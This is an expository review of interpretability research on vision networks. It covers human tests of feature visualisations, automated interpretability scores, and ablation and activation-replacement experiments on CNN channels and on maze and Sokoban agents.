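According to a theorem by Geirhos and colleagues, the image that most excites a channel can't guarantee good predictions about other images, but people might still predict real channels well. Two groups have tested this by showing people pictures of a channel and then asking them about images they hadn't seen.

### Choosing between two photographs

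*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test that most later studies use. Participants see nine images that strongly excite a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that excite it least. They then choose which of two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, excites the channel more. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

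Participants were right 92 per cent of the time with photographs as examples and 82 per cent with synthesised images. With no examples, they did little better than guessing. They were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

The test may favour photographs, because the two new images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mostly want to explain how networks respond to natural images. A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number of examples.

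| Examples | Photographs | Synthesised images |
|---|---|---|
| One strong image | 73% | 64% |
| Nine strong and nine weak images | 91% | 72% |

A single image, which is what many publications show, was much less helpful than a full set. The score for synthesised images was also 10 points lower than in the first experiment, although the format was the same. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. People scored only slightly higher on channels picked by hand for their clear pictures than on random ones, and the difference wasn't significant.

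These figures are close to an upper limit, because Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as possible. They also say they were often surprised when participants found the right photograph, and couldn't explain how the participants had done it.

### Predicting the effect of covering a patch

Someone who knows what excites a channel should also be able to tell which part of a photograph excites it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this with 323 online participants in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). The researchers took photographs that strongly excited a channel and made two copies of each. They covered part of each copy with a 90 × 90 pixel square, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the channel more.

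Without any examples, participants were right 60 per cent of the time. Seeing nine synthesised images raised this to about 67 per cent, as did seeing nine photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the participants.

Much of this performance is possible without knowing anything about the channel. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave 63 per cent accuracy, and so did always choosing the copy in which the square hid the more uniform region. People who saw the examples scored about 7 points higher than people guessing from the photograph alone, and about 4 points higher than either rule.

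Participants did better when the two copies differed more in activation, and some channels were much easier than others. The square had a fixed size, so it couldn't always cover exactly the part that mattered. But the results suggest that pictures of a channel don't give people a good idea of which pixels drive it, which is what a saliency map is meant to show.

### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

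*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the two-photograph test to compare nine networks. The study tested 767 units, mostly channels averaged over their positions, with more than 1,900 online participants. About 30 people took the test for each unit.

When the examples were photographs, people answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every network. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million, but none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. The researchers chose the sample size to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, so they may have missed a smaller effect of scale.

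Zimmermann and colleagues found synthesised images less helpful than photographs in every network where they compared the two. Adversarial training made the synthesised images of a ResNet-50 more helpful, but photographs still worked better. They left vision transformers out of the comparison. They considered using the method of Ghiasi and colleagues for these, but objected that one of its steps adds strong noise to the image, which amounts to a random search.

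The score of 80 per cent applies only to photographs at the extremes of a unit's range. For two networks, the researchers repeated the test with new photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Scores fell sharply, and with synthesised examples they were close to chance. Units that were easy in the original test weren't necessarily easy in the harder one. People could often recognise what activated a unit most, but this told them much less about its other responses.

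The researchers also looked for properties that make a unit easy to predict. Units whose feature maps had strong local contrast were no easier than others, with correlations between −0.24 and 0.14 depending on the network. How often a unit's whole map was blank also made little difference.

### A program in place of people

Testing every unit of GoogLeNet with people would cost about 25,000 dollars. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. For each new photograph q, they calculate

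d(q) = (average similarity to the strong examples) − (average similarity to the weak examples)

The estimated probability of a correct answer is then

σ(α · (d(strong photograph) − d(weak photograph)))

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α is a constant fitted to human scores. The paper gives α as 0.16, but the result could then never exceed 0.65, and some units score 0.99. The program presumably divides by 0.16 instead of multiplying. A difference of 0.3 would then give a probability of 0.87.

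The automated scores closely match the human ones, with a correlation of 0.80 for individual units. Because the human scores are noisy, the highest correlation one could expect was about 0.82. The researchers also used the program to find the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks. The 236 people who took the test did much better on the units the program had rated easy.

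Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. The best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every network, so the averages differed mainly because some networks had more units that were hard to predict. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5.

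Scores also varied with depth. They started high in the first layers, dipped, rose steadily through most of the network and fell again in the last tenth. Units in wider layers tended to score higher, which would make sense if extra channels reduce the need for superposition, but width may simply correlate with depth. Units in linear and convolutional layers scored slightly higher than those in normalisation layers.

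In a ResNet-50 that the researchers trained themselves, the average rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined as the network became more accurate. They suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones. The untrained network already scored above chance, so a good score doesn't show that a unit has learned anything. The example images suggest that the untrained network's units responded mainly to colour.

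The researchers excluded units that gave practically the same value for every training image, because the program can't score a unit that never varies. Of the 835 networks, 256 had no such units, and in 22 they made up more than 5 per cent of the units.

### Getting the answer by elimination

In the two-photograph test, people can find the right answer without knowing what excites the unit. If the weak examples include corn and one of the new photographs shows corn, the other photograph must be the answer. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues measured how much this helps in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (May 2026). They replaced the strong examples with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, at place 25,000 out of 50,000, which carry almost no information about what excites it. Chance would give 50 per cent, but people scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32,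 a vision transformer.

This may explain some of the correct answers that surprised Borowski and colleagues. Three of their participants said that the weak examples had been important to their decisions. It may also explain part of the advantage of photographs, since a new photograph is easier to match with weak examples that are photographs too. But it can't explain the whole advantage, because participants also did better with photographs when they saw one strong image and no weak ones.

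The automated score has the same weakness. Suppose the strong photograph resembles both sets of examples equally (d = 0), while the weak photograph closely resembles the weak examples (d = −0.3). The difference of 0.3 gives the unit a score of 0.87, even though the strong photograph is no more similar to the strong examples than to the weak ones.

Elimination also makes it harder to compare networks. In the nine-network study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 scored 80 per cent. Colin and colleagues subtract the control scores, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead. One can also correct for elimination by assuming that participants either recognise the answer from the strong examples or do as well as people in the control. If p is the original score and g the control score, the share of answers they recognise is (p − g)/(1 − g).

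| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 83% | 80% |
| Control score | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Original minus control | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Share of answers recognised | 57.5% | 56.9% |

With the second correction, the networks' scores are practically equal. The control shows that their raw scores aren't comparable, but not which network is easier to understand.

Forced choice also overstates understanding in ways that the control doesn't measure. Participants only have to match images, so they may succeed without being able to name the pattern or point to it. They can even score well on a polysemantic channel. If the strong examples for channel 1660 include both clocks and cauliflowers, a participant can correctly match a new photograph of a clock to the clocks.

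### Channels compared with dictionary features

Low scores may also reflect the choice of channels as the unit of study. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared 80 channels (which they call neurons) from each of two networks with features learned from the same layers. For each channel, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most, used CRAFT to find ten features in those photographs, and kept the feature that was most often the strongest. CRAFT approximates a layer's activity as a sum of a few learned patterns with no negative values.

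The first experiment used the standard test. In the other two, the researchers tried to prevent elimination by choosing weak examples from the same or related categories as the strong ones. For example, if the strong examples showed fish, the weak ones would ideally show fish too.

| Network | Weak examples | Channels | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 78.8% | 83.5% |
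| ResNet-50 | Matched by category | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Matched by category | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People found the features easier to recognise than the channels in all three experiments, which involved 481 participants in total. In both networks, scores for features rose with depth, while the trend for channels was weaker and not significant. The features contributed at least as much to the networks' decisions as the channels did, so their advantage didn't come from choosing features the networks hardly used.

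The size of the advantage partly reflects how the researchers chose the features. They kept the most common pattern among a channel's strongest photographs and left out the rarer ones. This is a good way to show that a channel mixes several patterns, but a random selection of features from the dictionary might have scored lower. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used their automated score to compare a layer's original units with sparse autoencoder features and found no systematic difference. They describe that analysis as exploratory, and their features came from a different method.

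The choice of unit also affected the comparison between networks. ResNet-50 scored higher than VGG16 on features, but the two did not differ significantly on channels. Colin and colleagues think ResNet-50 relies more on superposition, because its features were spread over more channels. They acknowledge that matching by category only partly prevented participants from answering by elimination.

### Clicking on a feature and describing it

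Colin and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced forced choice with two other tasks. They trained sparse autoencoders on the final layer of six vision transformers and chose features that mattered to the classification of 559 ImageNet photographs. For each feature, participants saw a synthesised image, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and RISE heatmaps showing where in those photographs it responded. Participants then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph or described the feature in their own words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

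The score for a click depends on the new photograph's heatmap. Let F be the share of pixels that are no brighter than the clicked one, and m the share that are no brighter than the heatmap's average. The score is

0.5 · F/m if F is below m, and 0.5 + 0.5 · (F − m)/(1 − m) otherwise

A click on a pixel of average brightness scores 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance. But random clicks would average 0.75 − 0.5m, where m is the share of the heatmap that is darker than average. If a feature responds in one small spot and m is 0.8, random clicks would average 0.35. Comparing scores with 0.5 therefore somewhat understates how well people predict features that respond in small areas.

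The researchers used CLIP to measure how well each description matched the regions that most excited the feature. Unrelated text scores about 0.19 on this measure. They also measured how similar different people's descriptions were, and participants rated their own confidence from 1 to 5.

| Network | Click score | Match of description to image | Agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
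| Supervised ViT-S | 80.3% | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised ViT-B | 86.0% | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0% | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6% | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7% | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4% | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The last four are foundation models, trained on large collections of images for general use. On both tasks, all four scored lower than ViT-B, a model of the same size trained on labelled images. When the researchers replaced CLIP with six other programs for scoring descriptions, ViT-B still came first among the five models of this size, and SigLIP came last.

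The gap in click scores depends on the heatmap method. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B scored 73.8 per cent, DINOv3 72.4 and CLIP 72.2, so ViT-B still led these two models, but by less than 2 points. The choice of features may also have favoured ViT-B, because a feature had to matter for sorting ImageNet photographs into labelled classes, which resembles what supervised models learn to do.

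People can do well in the click task without understanding a feature, even though there is no second photograph to eliminate. Someone who always clicks on the main object will score well if most features respond there, much as choosing the copy with the less covered object worked in the 2021 study. Repeating the task with uninformative examples would show how much this strategy raises scores for each model.

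The researchers retrained each autoencoder from a different random start to check that the results didn't depend on a single training run. Between 50 and 84 per cent of the original features had a close match, depending on the model. Counting only the matched features changed the click scores by at most 3.3 points.

Models whose features responded in smaller areas got higher scores. The researchers measured this with an index that is 0 if a heatmap is uniform and 1 if a single pixel contains all the activity. The index's correlation with the scores was 0.91 for clicks, 0.99 for how well descriptions matched the images, and 0.82 for agreement. A plausible explanation is that a small bright area gives people something definite to look at, while with a large one they have to guess what its parts have in common.

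However, these correlations come from only six models, which also differ in other ways, such as their training data. The paper calls them rank correlations, but six models without ties can't produce a rank correlation of 0.91 or 0.99. They are probably ordinary correlations, which one unusual model can strongly affect. In the nine-network study, units with more concentrated feature maps weren't easier to predict, although that study compared individual units instead of model averages and used a different measure of concentration. Checking whether the more local features within each model get higher scores would be a better test, because it would use hundreds of features instead of six averages.

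The small number of models also weakens the claim that a model's ability is unrelated to how interpretable it is. Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between click scores and ImageNet accuracy, but their estimate was −0.48, close to the correlation of about −0.5 that the automated study found across 835 networks.

People's confidence was a poor guide to which models they understood. They were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for clicks and agreement and the second-lowest for how well descriptions matched the images. In the nine-network study, confident answers were more often correct when the examples were photographs, but with synthesised images this was true for at most two networks. Confidence in an answer about a synthesised image is therefore little evidence that the answer is right.

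## Removing or changing a channel to test what it does

Researchers test whether a network needs a channel by changing the channel's values while the network runs and measuring the effect on the output. Ablation fixes the channel at one value for every image, so it no longer carries information. Activation replacement gives the channel the values it had on a different image.

### What to put in the channel's place

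Suppose a quarter of all photographs contain snow, and a channel has the value 5 on those and 1 on the rest. Its mean is then 2. Suppose also that the score for "ski resort" includes twice the channel's value. The table shows how the score changes when a researcher replaces the channel's value.

| Substitute | New value | Change on a photograph with snow | Change on a photograph without snow |
|---|---|---|---|
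| Zero | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| Mean | 2 | −6 | +2 |
| Value from another photograph with snow | 5 | 0 | +8 |
| Value from another photograph without snow | 1 | −8 | 0 |

Setting the channel to zero lowers the score even where there is no snow, because it also removes the constant 1 that the later layers normally receive. Replacing its value with the mean, 2, preserves the channel's typical level, but no real photograph gives the channel that value. A value copied from another photograph is always one the channel can take. Copying also allows a more specific test. If the channel carries only information about snow, swapping its values between two snowy photographs should change nothing, however different the photographs are.

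In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablated channels in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. As they ablated more channels, accuracy fell faster when they fixed each channel at its mean than when they set it to zero. They warn that a value the channel rarely has can do damage by itself. This may explain the result, since zero is common after a ReLU, while a layer with many channels at their means doesn't resemble the layer's state on any real image.

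### Whether selective channels matter

Morcos and colleagues tested whether the channels that respond mainly to one class are the ones a network depends on. They set units to zero one at a time in three networks and compared the rise in test loss with each unit's class-conditional mean selectivity. In a small fully connected network that reads digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet also showed no sign that selective channels mattered more.

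Layer depth probably accounts for some of the negative correlation between selectivity and damage. Selectivity rises with depth, and removing channels from early layers does more damage, so pooling the layers would give a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any of them. When analyzed separately, the early layers still showed a negative correlation, but the later ones showed none.

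They concluded that highly selective units may harm a network's performance, and that methods such as feature visualisation may therefore mislead. The ablations don't establish the first conclusion. If removing a unit barely changes the loss, the network can do without it, but showing that the unit does harm would require evidence that the network improves when it is removed.

The measured effect of removing a channel also depends on which accuracy is reported. When every class has the same number of test images, overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class. In a network with 365 classes, a fall from 100 per cent to 0 in one class therefore lowers overall accuracy by only 100/365, or about 0.27 percentage points.

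In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured how removing a channel changes accuracy on each class. One channel in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23 percentage points and on "bedroom" by 15. Removing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. More than half of the channels in the layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed.

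The largest of 365 per-class accuracy drops will often look large by chance, especially with only 200 test images per class. As a control, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations at random, set one of the new directions to zero, and rotated back. This reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class by less than removing a real channel did, so chance alone doesn't explain the large drops.

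They also confirmed the earlier finding. The more selective a channel was, the less its removal lowered overall accuracy, but the more it lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class. Both sets of results can be correct, because removing a channel that matters a great deal to two classes and not at all to the other 363 barely changes the average.

What a channel responds to is also a useful but imperfect guide to what its removal will damage. Zhou and colleagues measured how well each channel's feature maps matched labelled concepts, then trained a simple classifier to predict from these scores which class would be damaged most by removing the channel. On networks it had not seen in training, the classifier named the right class for 38.7 per cent of channels, compared with 0.3 per cent for a random guess among 365 classes. It was still wrong for about three channels in five, which is a reason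 to run the ablation instead of inferring its result from a picture.

Bau and colleagues extended the ski-resort experiment from one channel to groups of channels. They ranked the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of their scene-classifying VGG-16 by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on "ski resort" in training images. They then removed groups of channels and tested the network on new images. The four most important channels matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

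| Channels removed | "Ski resort" against other scenes (guessing: 50%) | All 365 classes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty channels are therefore almost enough to recognise a ski resort, and the network can hardly recognise one without them. The same pattern held across the other classes. Removing the 20 most important channels for a class reduced average accuracy to 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points. Someone who looked only at the last column would conclude that the 20 channels hardly matter.

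### Whether a network has to learn selective channels

An ablation shows what a finished network depends on. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that it can't show whether the network had to learn selective channels in the first place, because training shaped all the other channels on the assumption that the removed one would be there. They changed the training instead, by minimising

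classification loss − α · (average selectivity of the channels)

A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. They applied this to a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. With α at −1, average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and accuracy rose from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. As they reduced selectivity further, accuracy fell back to its original level only when selectivity reached 0.12. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, they reduced selectivity about twentyfold and lost about 2 points of accuracy. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength they tried, eventually to about 25 per cent on Tiny ImageNet.

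The penalty might have shifted selectivity from single channels to combinations of channels, which it didn't apply to. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted sum of channels with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew stronger, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. In those two layers, which are among the ones where researchers most often look for object detectors, the penalty may only have made the information about classes harder to see in single channels.

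Low class selectivity also doesn't mean that a channel lacks a clear meaning. Suppose a channel detects fur perfectly, with a mean activation of 4 on half of the 200 classes and 0 on the rest. Its selectivity is only about 0.34, because 99 other classes excite it as much as the top one. The experiment therefore shows that networks can do without channels devoted to single classes, but not that they can do without channels for fur or snow. It also doesn't make the bed channel any less important to the AlexNet that has one.

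### How much of the effect comes from the strongest images

Pictures of a channel usually show the images that excite it most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a channel's effect those images account for. They set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero and recorded its impact I on each of 50,000 photographs, averaging the changes in accuracy and loss after expressing each as a share of the network's total. The Top Impact of a fraction β of the images is

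TI(β) = (Σ |I| over the fraction β with the highest activations) / (Σ |I| over all images)

If every image counted equally, TI(β) would equal β.

| Images included | Share of all images | Top Impact, first layer | Top Impact, last stage | Top Impact, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
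| 5,000 | 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

In the last stage, each of the top 100 images matters about ten times as much as an average image. But together they account for only 2 per cent of the channel's effect, so a name that fits all 100 may describe very little of what the channel does.

Replacing the channel's value with zero probably makes its effect look more spread out across images than it is. In the snow example, the snowy quarter of the photographs accounts for 62.5 per cent of the total change in the score when the substitute is zero, 50 per cent when it is the mean, and all of the change when it is 1, the channel's value without snow. A channel that is slightly active on every image will appear to matter on every image if a researcher sets it to zero, even if that slight activity is always the same. Repeating the measurement with other substitutes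 would show how much the result depends on the choice of substitute.

Oikarinen and Weng also used replacement to test descriptions of channels. A program predicts the channel's activation on each image from the description alone, and the network then runs with the predicted values in place of the real ones. The description's score is

1 − (total change in loss with the predicted values) / (total change in loss with the channel's mean)

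A perfect description scores 1, and one no better than always predicting the mean scores 0. Descriptions that combine several weighted concepts scored more than three times as high as the single descriptions that earlier methods give each channel. A single description can miss part of what a channel responds to. For example, channel 136 in the last stage responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so its top images don't show the dog-like animals.

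### Channels that track the cheese in a maze

Researchers can also raise a channel's values. In a network that generates pictures of churches, Bau and colleagues switched on 20 channels associated with doors at a chosen location. A door appeared if the location was on a building, but not if it was in the sky or on a tree. The effect of raising a channel's values therefore depends on the activity in the rest of the network.

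Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, used this kind of change to study an agent, a network that sees a maze from above and chooses how to move a mouse through it. Other researchers had trained it with cheese always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese or towards the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated, it reached the cheese 71 per cent of the time.

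A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 values. Mini and colleagues looked at the feature maps and found eleven channels with positive values where the cheese was. When they moved the cheese, the positive values moved with it. At this point the evidence was a match between a map and something in the image, the same as for any object detector.

They then replaced the eleven maps with maps from other mazes. If the channels passed only the cheese's location to the later layers, maps from a maze with its cheese in the same place should have left the mouse's behaviour unchanged. In 200 mazes, they checked the most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Replacement changed that move in 11 per cent of mazes when the maps came from a maze with its cheese in the same place, and in 40 per cent when the cheese was in a different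 place.

A second test averaged the change in move probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes, with eleven other randomly chosen channels as a control.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese's location differed. But even when the location was the same, replacing these channels had 70 per cent as much effect on this measure. They must therefore also carry other information, which the maps alone hadn't shown.

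In one experiment, Mini and colleagues changed only one of the layer's 32,768 values. They set a value in channel 55 to +5.5, and the mouse often went to the corresponding place in the maze instead of to the cheese. This worked less well the further the place was from the route to the top-right corner.

The researchers measured success as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the shortest path to each target. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, this averaged 0.647 when they changed only channel 55 and 0.695 when they changed all eleven channels. At 0.647, the mouse has about a 1 per cent chance (0.647¹⁰) of following a ten-step path without a wrong move. It may still arrive after a detour, but this is far from full control. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either change, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that the eleven channels don't cover.

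### A goal or a belief about location

Mini and colleagues describe the eleven channels as representing one of the network's goals. The channels could instead represent just a belief, in the loose sense of information that the cheese is in a certain place, while later layers determine whether the mouse goes there. Both readings predict that changing channel 55 will redirect the mouse.

Other results favour the second reading. When the researchers moved the signal far from the corner, the mouse often didn't go there, just as it often doesn't go to real cheese in such places. They also took the difference between the layer's values with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting this difference made the mouse pass by the cheese, and the median probability of turning towards it fell from 0.81 to 0.03 over 100 mazes. If the difference represented a desire for cheese, adding it should have raised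 this probability, but it didn't. This makes more sense if the subtraction hides the cheese from the later layers, since a network that has already detected the cheese gains little from a stronger signal.

The maze experiment can't show whether the channel holds the cheese's location or the agent's goal, because the agent uses the location only to go there. A better test would need an agent that has to approach the cheese in some mazes and avoid it in others. If the same change to the channel attracted the agent in the first kind of maze and repelled it in the second, the channel would hold a location and the goal would be held elsewhere in the network.

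Channels nearer the output are easier to interpret as instructions. In the last convolutional layer of the same network, channel 121 is most active when the way to the cheese is up, at least in mazes like those used in training. Setting this channel to zero raised the mouse's rate of finding the cheese from 40 to 52 per cent in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is seldom useful. This ablation does show that the channel was hurting performance, though only in mazes unlike the training ones.

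### Channels that store planned moves

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a convolutional network that plays it well. The network is recurrent, so it carries some of its activations over from one move to the next. These activations are in 96 channels, and the researchers inspected every one.

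They classed 59 of them as path channels. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means a box there will later move right. Some of these channels represent near-future moves and others represent moves further ahead, so the network can store plans for two boxes that will cross the same square in different directions.

To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues used a milder form of ablation. They set a channel's value from the previous step to zero and let the network recalculate the channel from the current state of the game. This erases what the channel had stored but leaves it working, with values closer to those it had in training. The share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 per cent when they did this to the 59 path channels and by 10.5 per cent when they did it to the other 37. Removing more channels usually does more damage, so they also repeated the test on 37 randomly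 chosen path channels. The share then fell by 41.3 per cent.

They then wrote new plans into the channels and checked whether the agent made the intended move in place of its original one.

| Channels changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next move | 98.9% to 99.7% |
| Box and agent paths together | 88.1% |
| Box paths | 86.3% |
| Agent paths | 53.2% |

The highest figures, those for the next-move channels, are the least surprising because these channels are close to the output. The figure for box paths is better evidence of a stored plan. The figure for agent paths, 53.2 per cent, probably understates their role, because they have an effect only when the agent isn't pushing a box and the test also included moves when it was.

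Taufeeque and colleagues also examined the weights that connect the path channels. Some weights extend a path by one square in the channel's direction. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. When two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. Cutting the connections between the "box down" and "box right" channels left both plans active at once, so the explanation doesn't rest on the channels' maps alone. They also found these mechanisms in four networks trained from other random starts, but left 21 of the 96 channels in the main network unexplained.

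### An agent without a channel for each goal

Networks don't always have such tidy channels, as a 2026 study of an agent with several goals shows. The agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, open the matching locks and reach a gem. In the later convolutional layers, no channel was devoted to a particular key. The same channels were active for every target, and only their average level of activity differed. A sparse autoencoder didn't separate the targets either. The first layer contained channels that detected individual objects, so the finding concerns how the network selects a target rather than how it recognises one.

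In this network, strongly negative values cover the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object, the values around the object's location rise towards zero. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end.

Setting activations to zero can add information instead of removing it, because zero can have its own meaning in a network. When the researcher set the activations to zero in three arms of a four-armed maze, the agent always went to the fourth, although nothing blocked the other three. The zeros had marked those three arms as finished. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, negative values mark squares where a plan can't go, so researchers have to work out what a negative value means in each network.

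Adding the same number to every value in a layer also changed where the agent went. Without any change, it went to the blue key first in 93 per cent of trials. Adding 4.8 throughout one layer made it go to the green key first in 94 per cent, probably because higher values resemble a later stage of the game, when the blue key has gone. That doesn't explain why subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52 per cent of trials. Most of these results come from one small network at one point in its training.

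### When the test gives the wrong answer

If two channels both detect snow and a later unit responds when either one is active, removing one channel changes nothing, but removing both destroys the response. Testing channels one at a time would therefore make both look unimportant. Testing every pair in a layer of 512 channels would take 130,816 ablations, and there are far more groups of three or more, so researchers usually build up a group step by step. Zhou and colleagues did this for each scene class, always adding the channel whose removal lowered accuracy on that class the most. Removing five channels lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points and removing ten lowered it by over 40, while removing random channels had almost no effect.

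Training can encourage such redundancy. Dropout switches off a random share of units at each training step, so the network learns not to depend on any particular one. Morcos and colleagues trained networks with dropout on randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. These networks tolerated ablation up to about the share of units that dropout had switched off, and beyond that their accuracy fell quickly. One would expect this if each network had made just enough copies of its information to withstand dropout.

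Other channels can also compensate. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the fifth layer of their AlexNet during training, removing a single channel from that layer afterwards did much less damage to any class, but removing one from the fourth layer did more, so the dependence on single channels had partly moved down a layer. Compensation can also happen while a trained network runs. In the Sokoban network, competing directions suppress each other, so erasing one plan can strengthen a competing one, and the change in behaviour then reflects both effects.

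Mini and colleagues chose the artificial value +5.5 by trying different values on one maze, and it is higher than channel 55's normal values at the cheese. The mouse follows this signal, which shows that later layers can respond to the channel, but they may respond differently to its ordinary values. Swapping in maps from real mazes is better evidence of how the network normally works, even though it redirects the mouse less strongly. But the combination of channels can still be unnatural, because the replaced channels come from one maze and the rest from another.

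To test channel 1660, one could show the network photographs of clocks and of cauliflowers, replacing the channel's map with maps from photographs that show neither object. If the scores for both classes fall clearly more than they do after the same replacement in random channels, the channel is polysemantic even by the stricter definition of Barez and colleagues. If only the clock score falls, the response to cauliflowers may be real but unused, or other channels may carry the same information. Replacing the channel together with the others that contribute most to "cauliflower" would help distinguish these possibilities.
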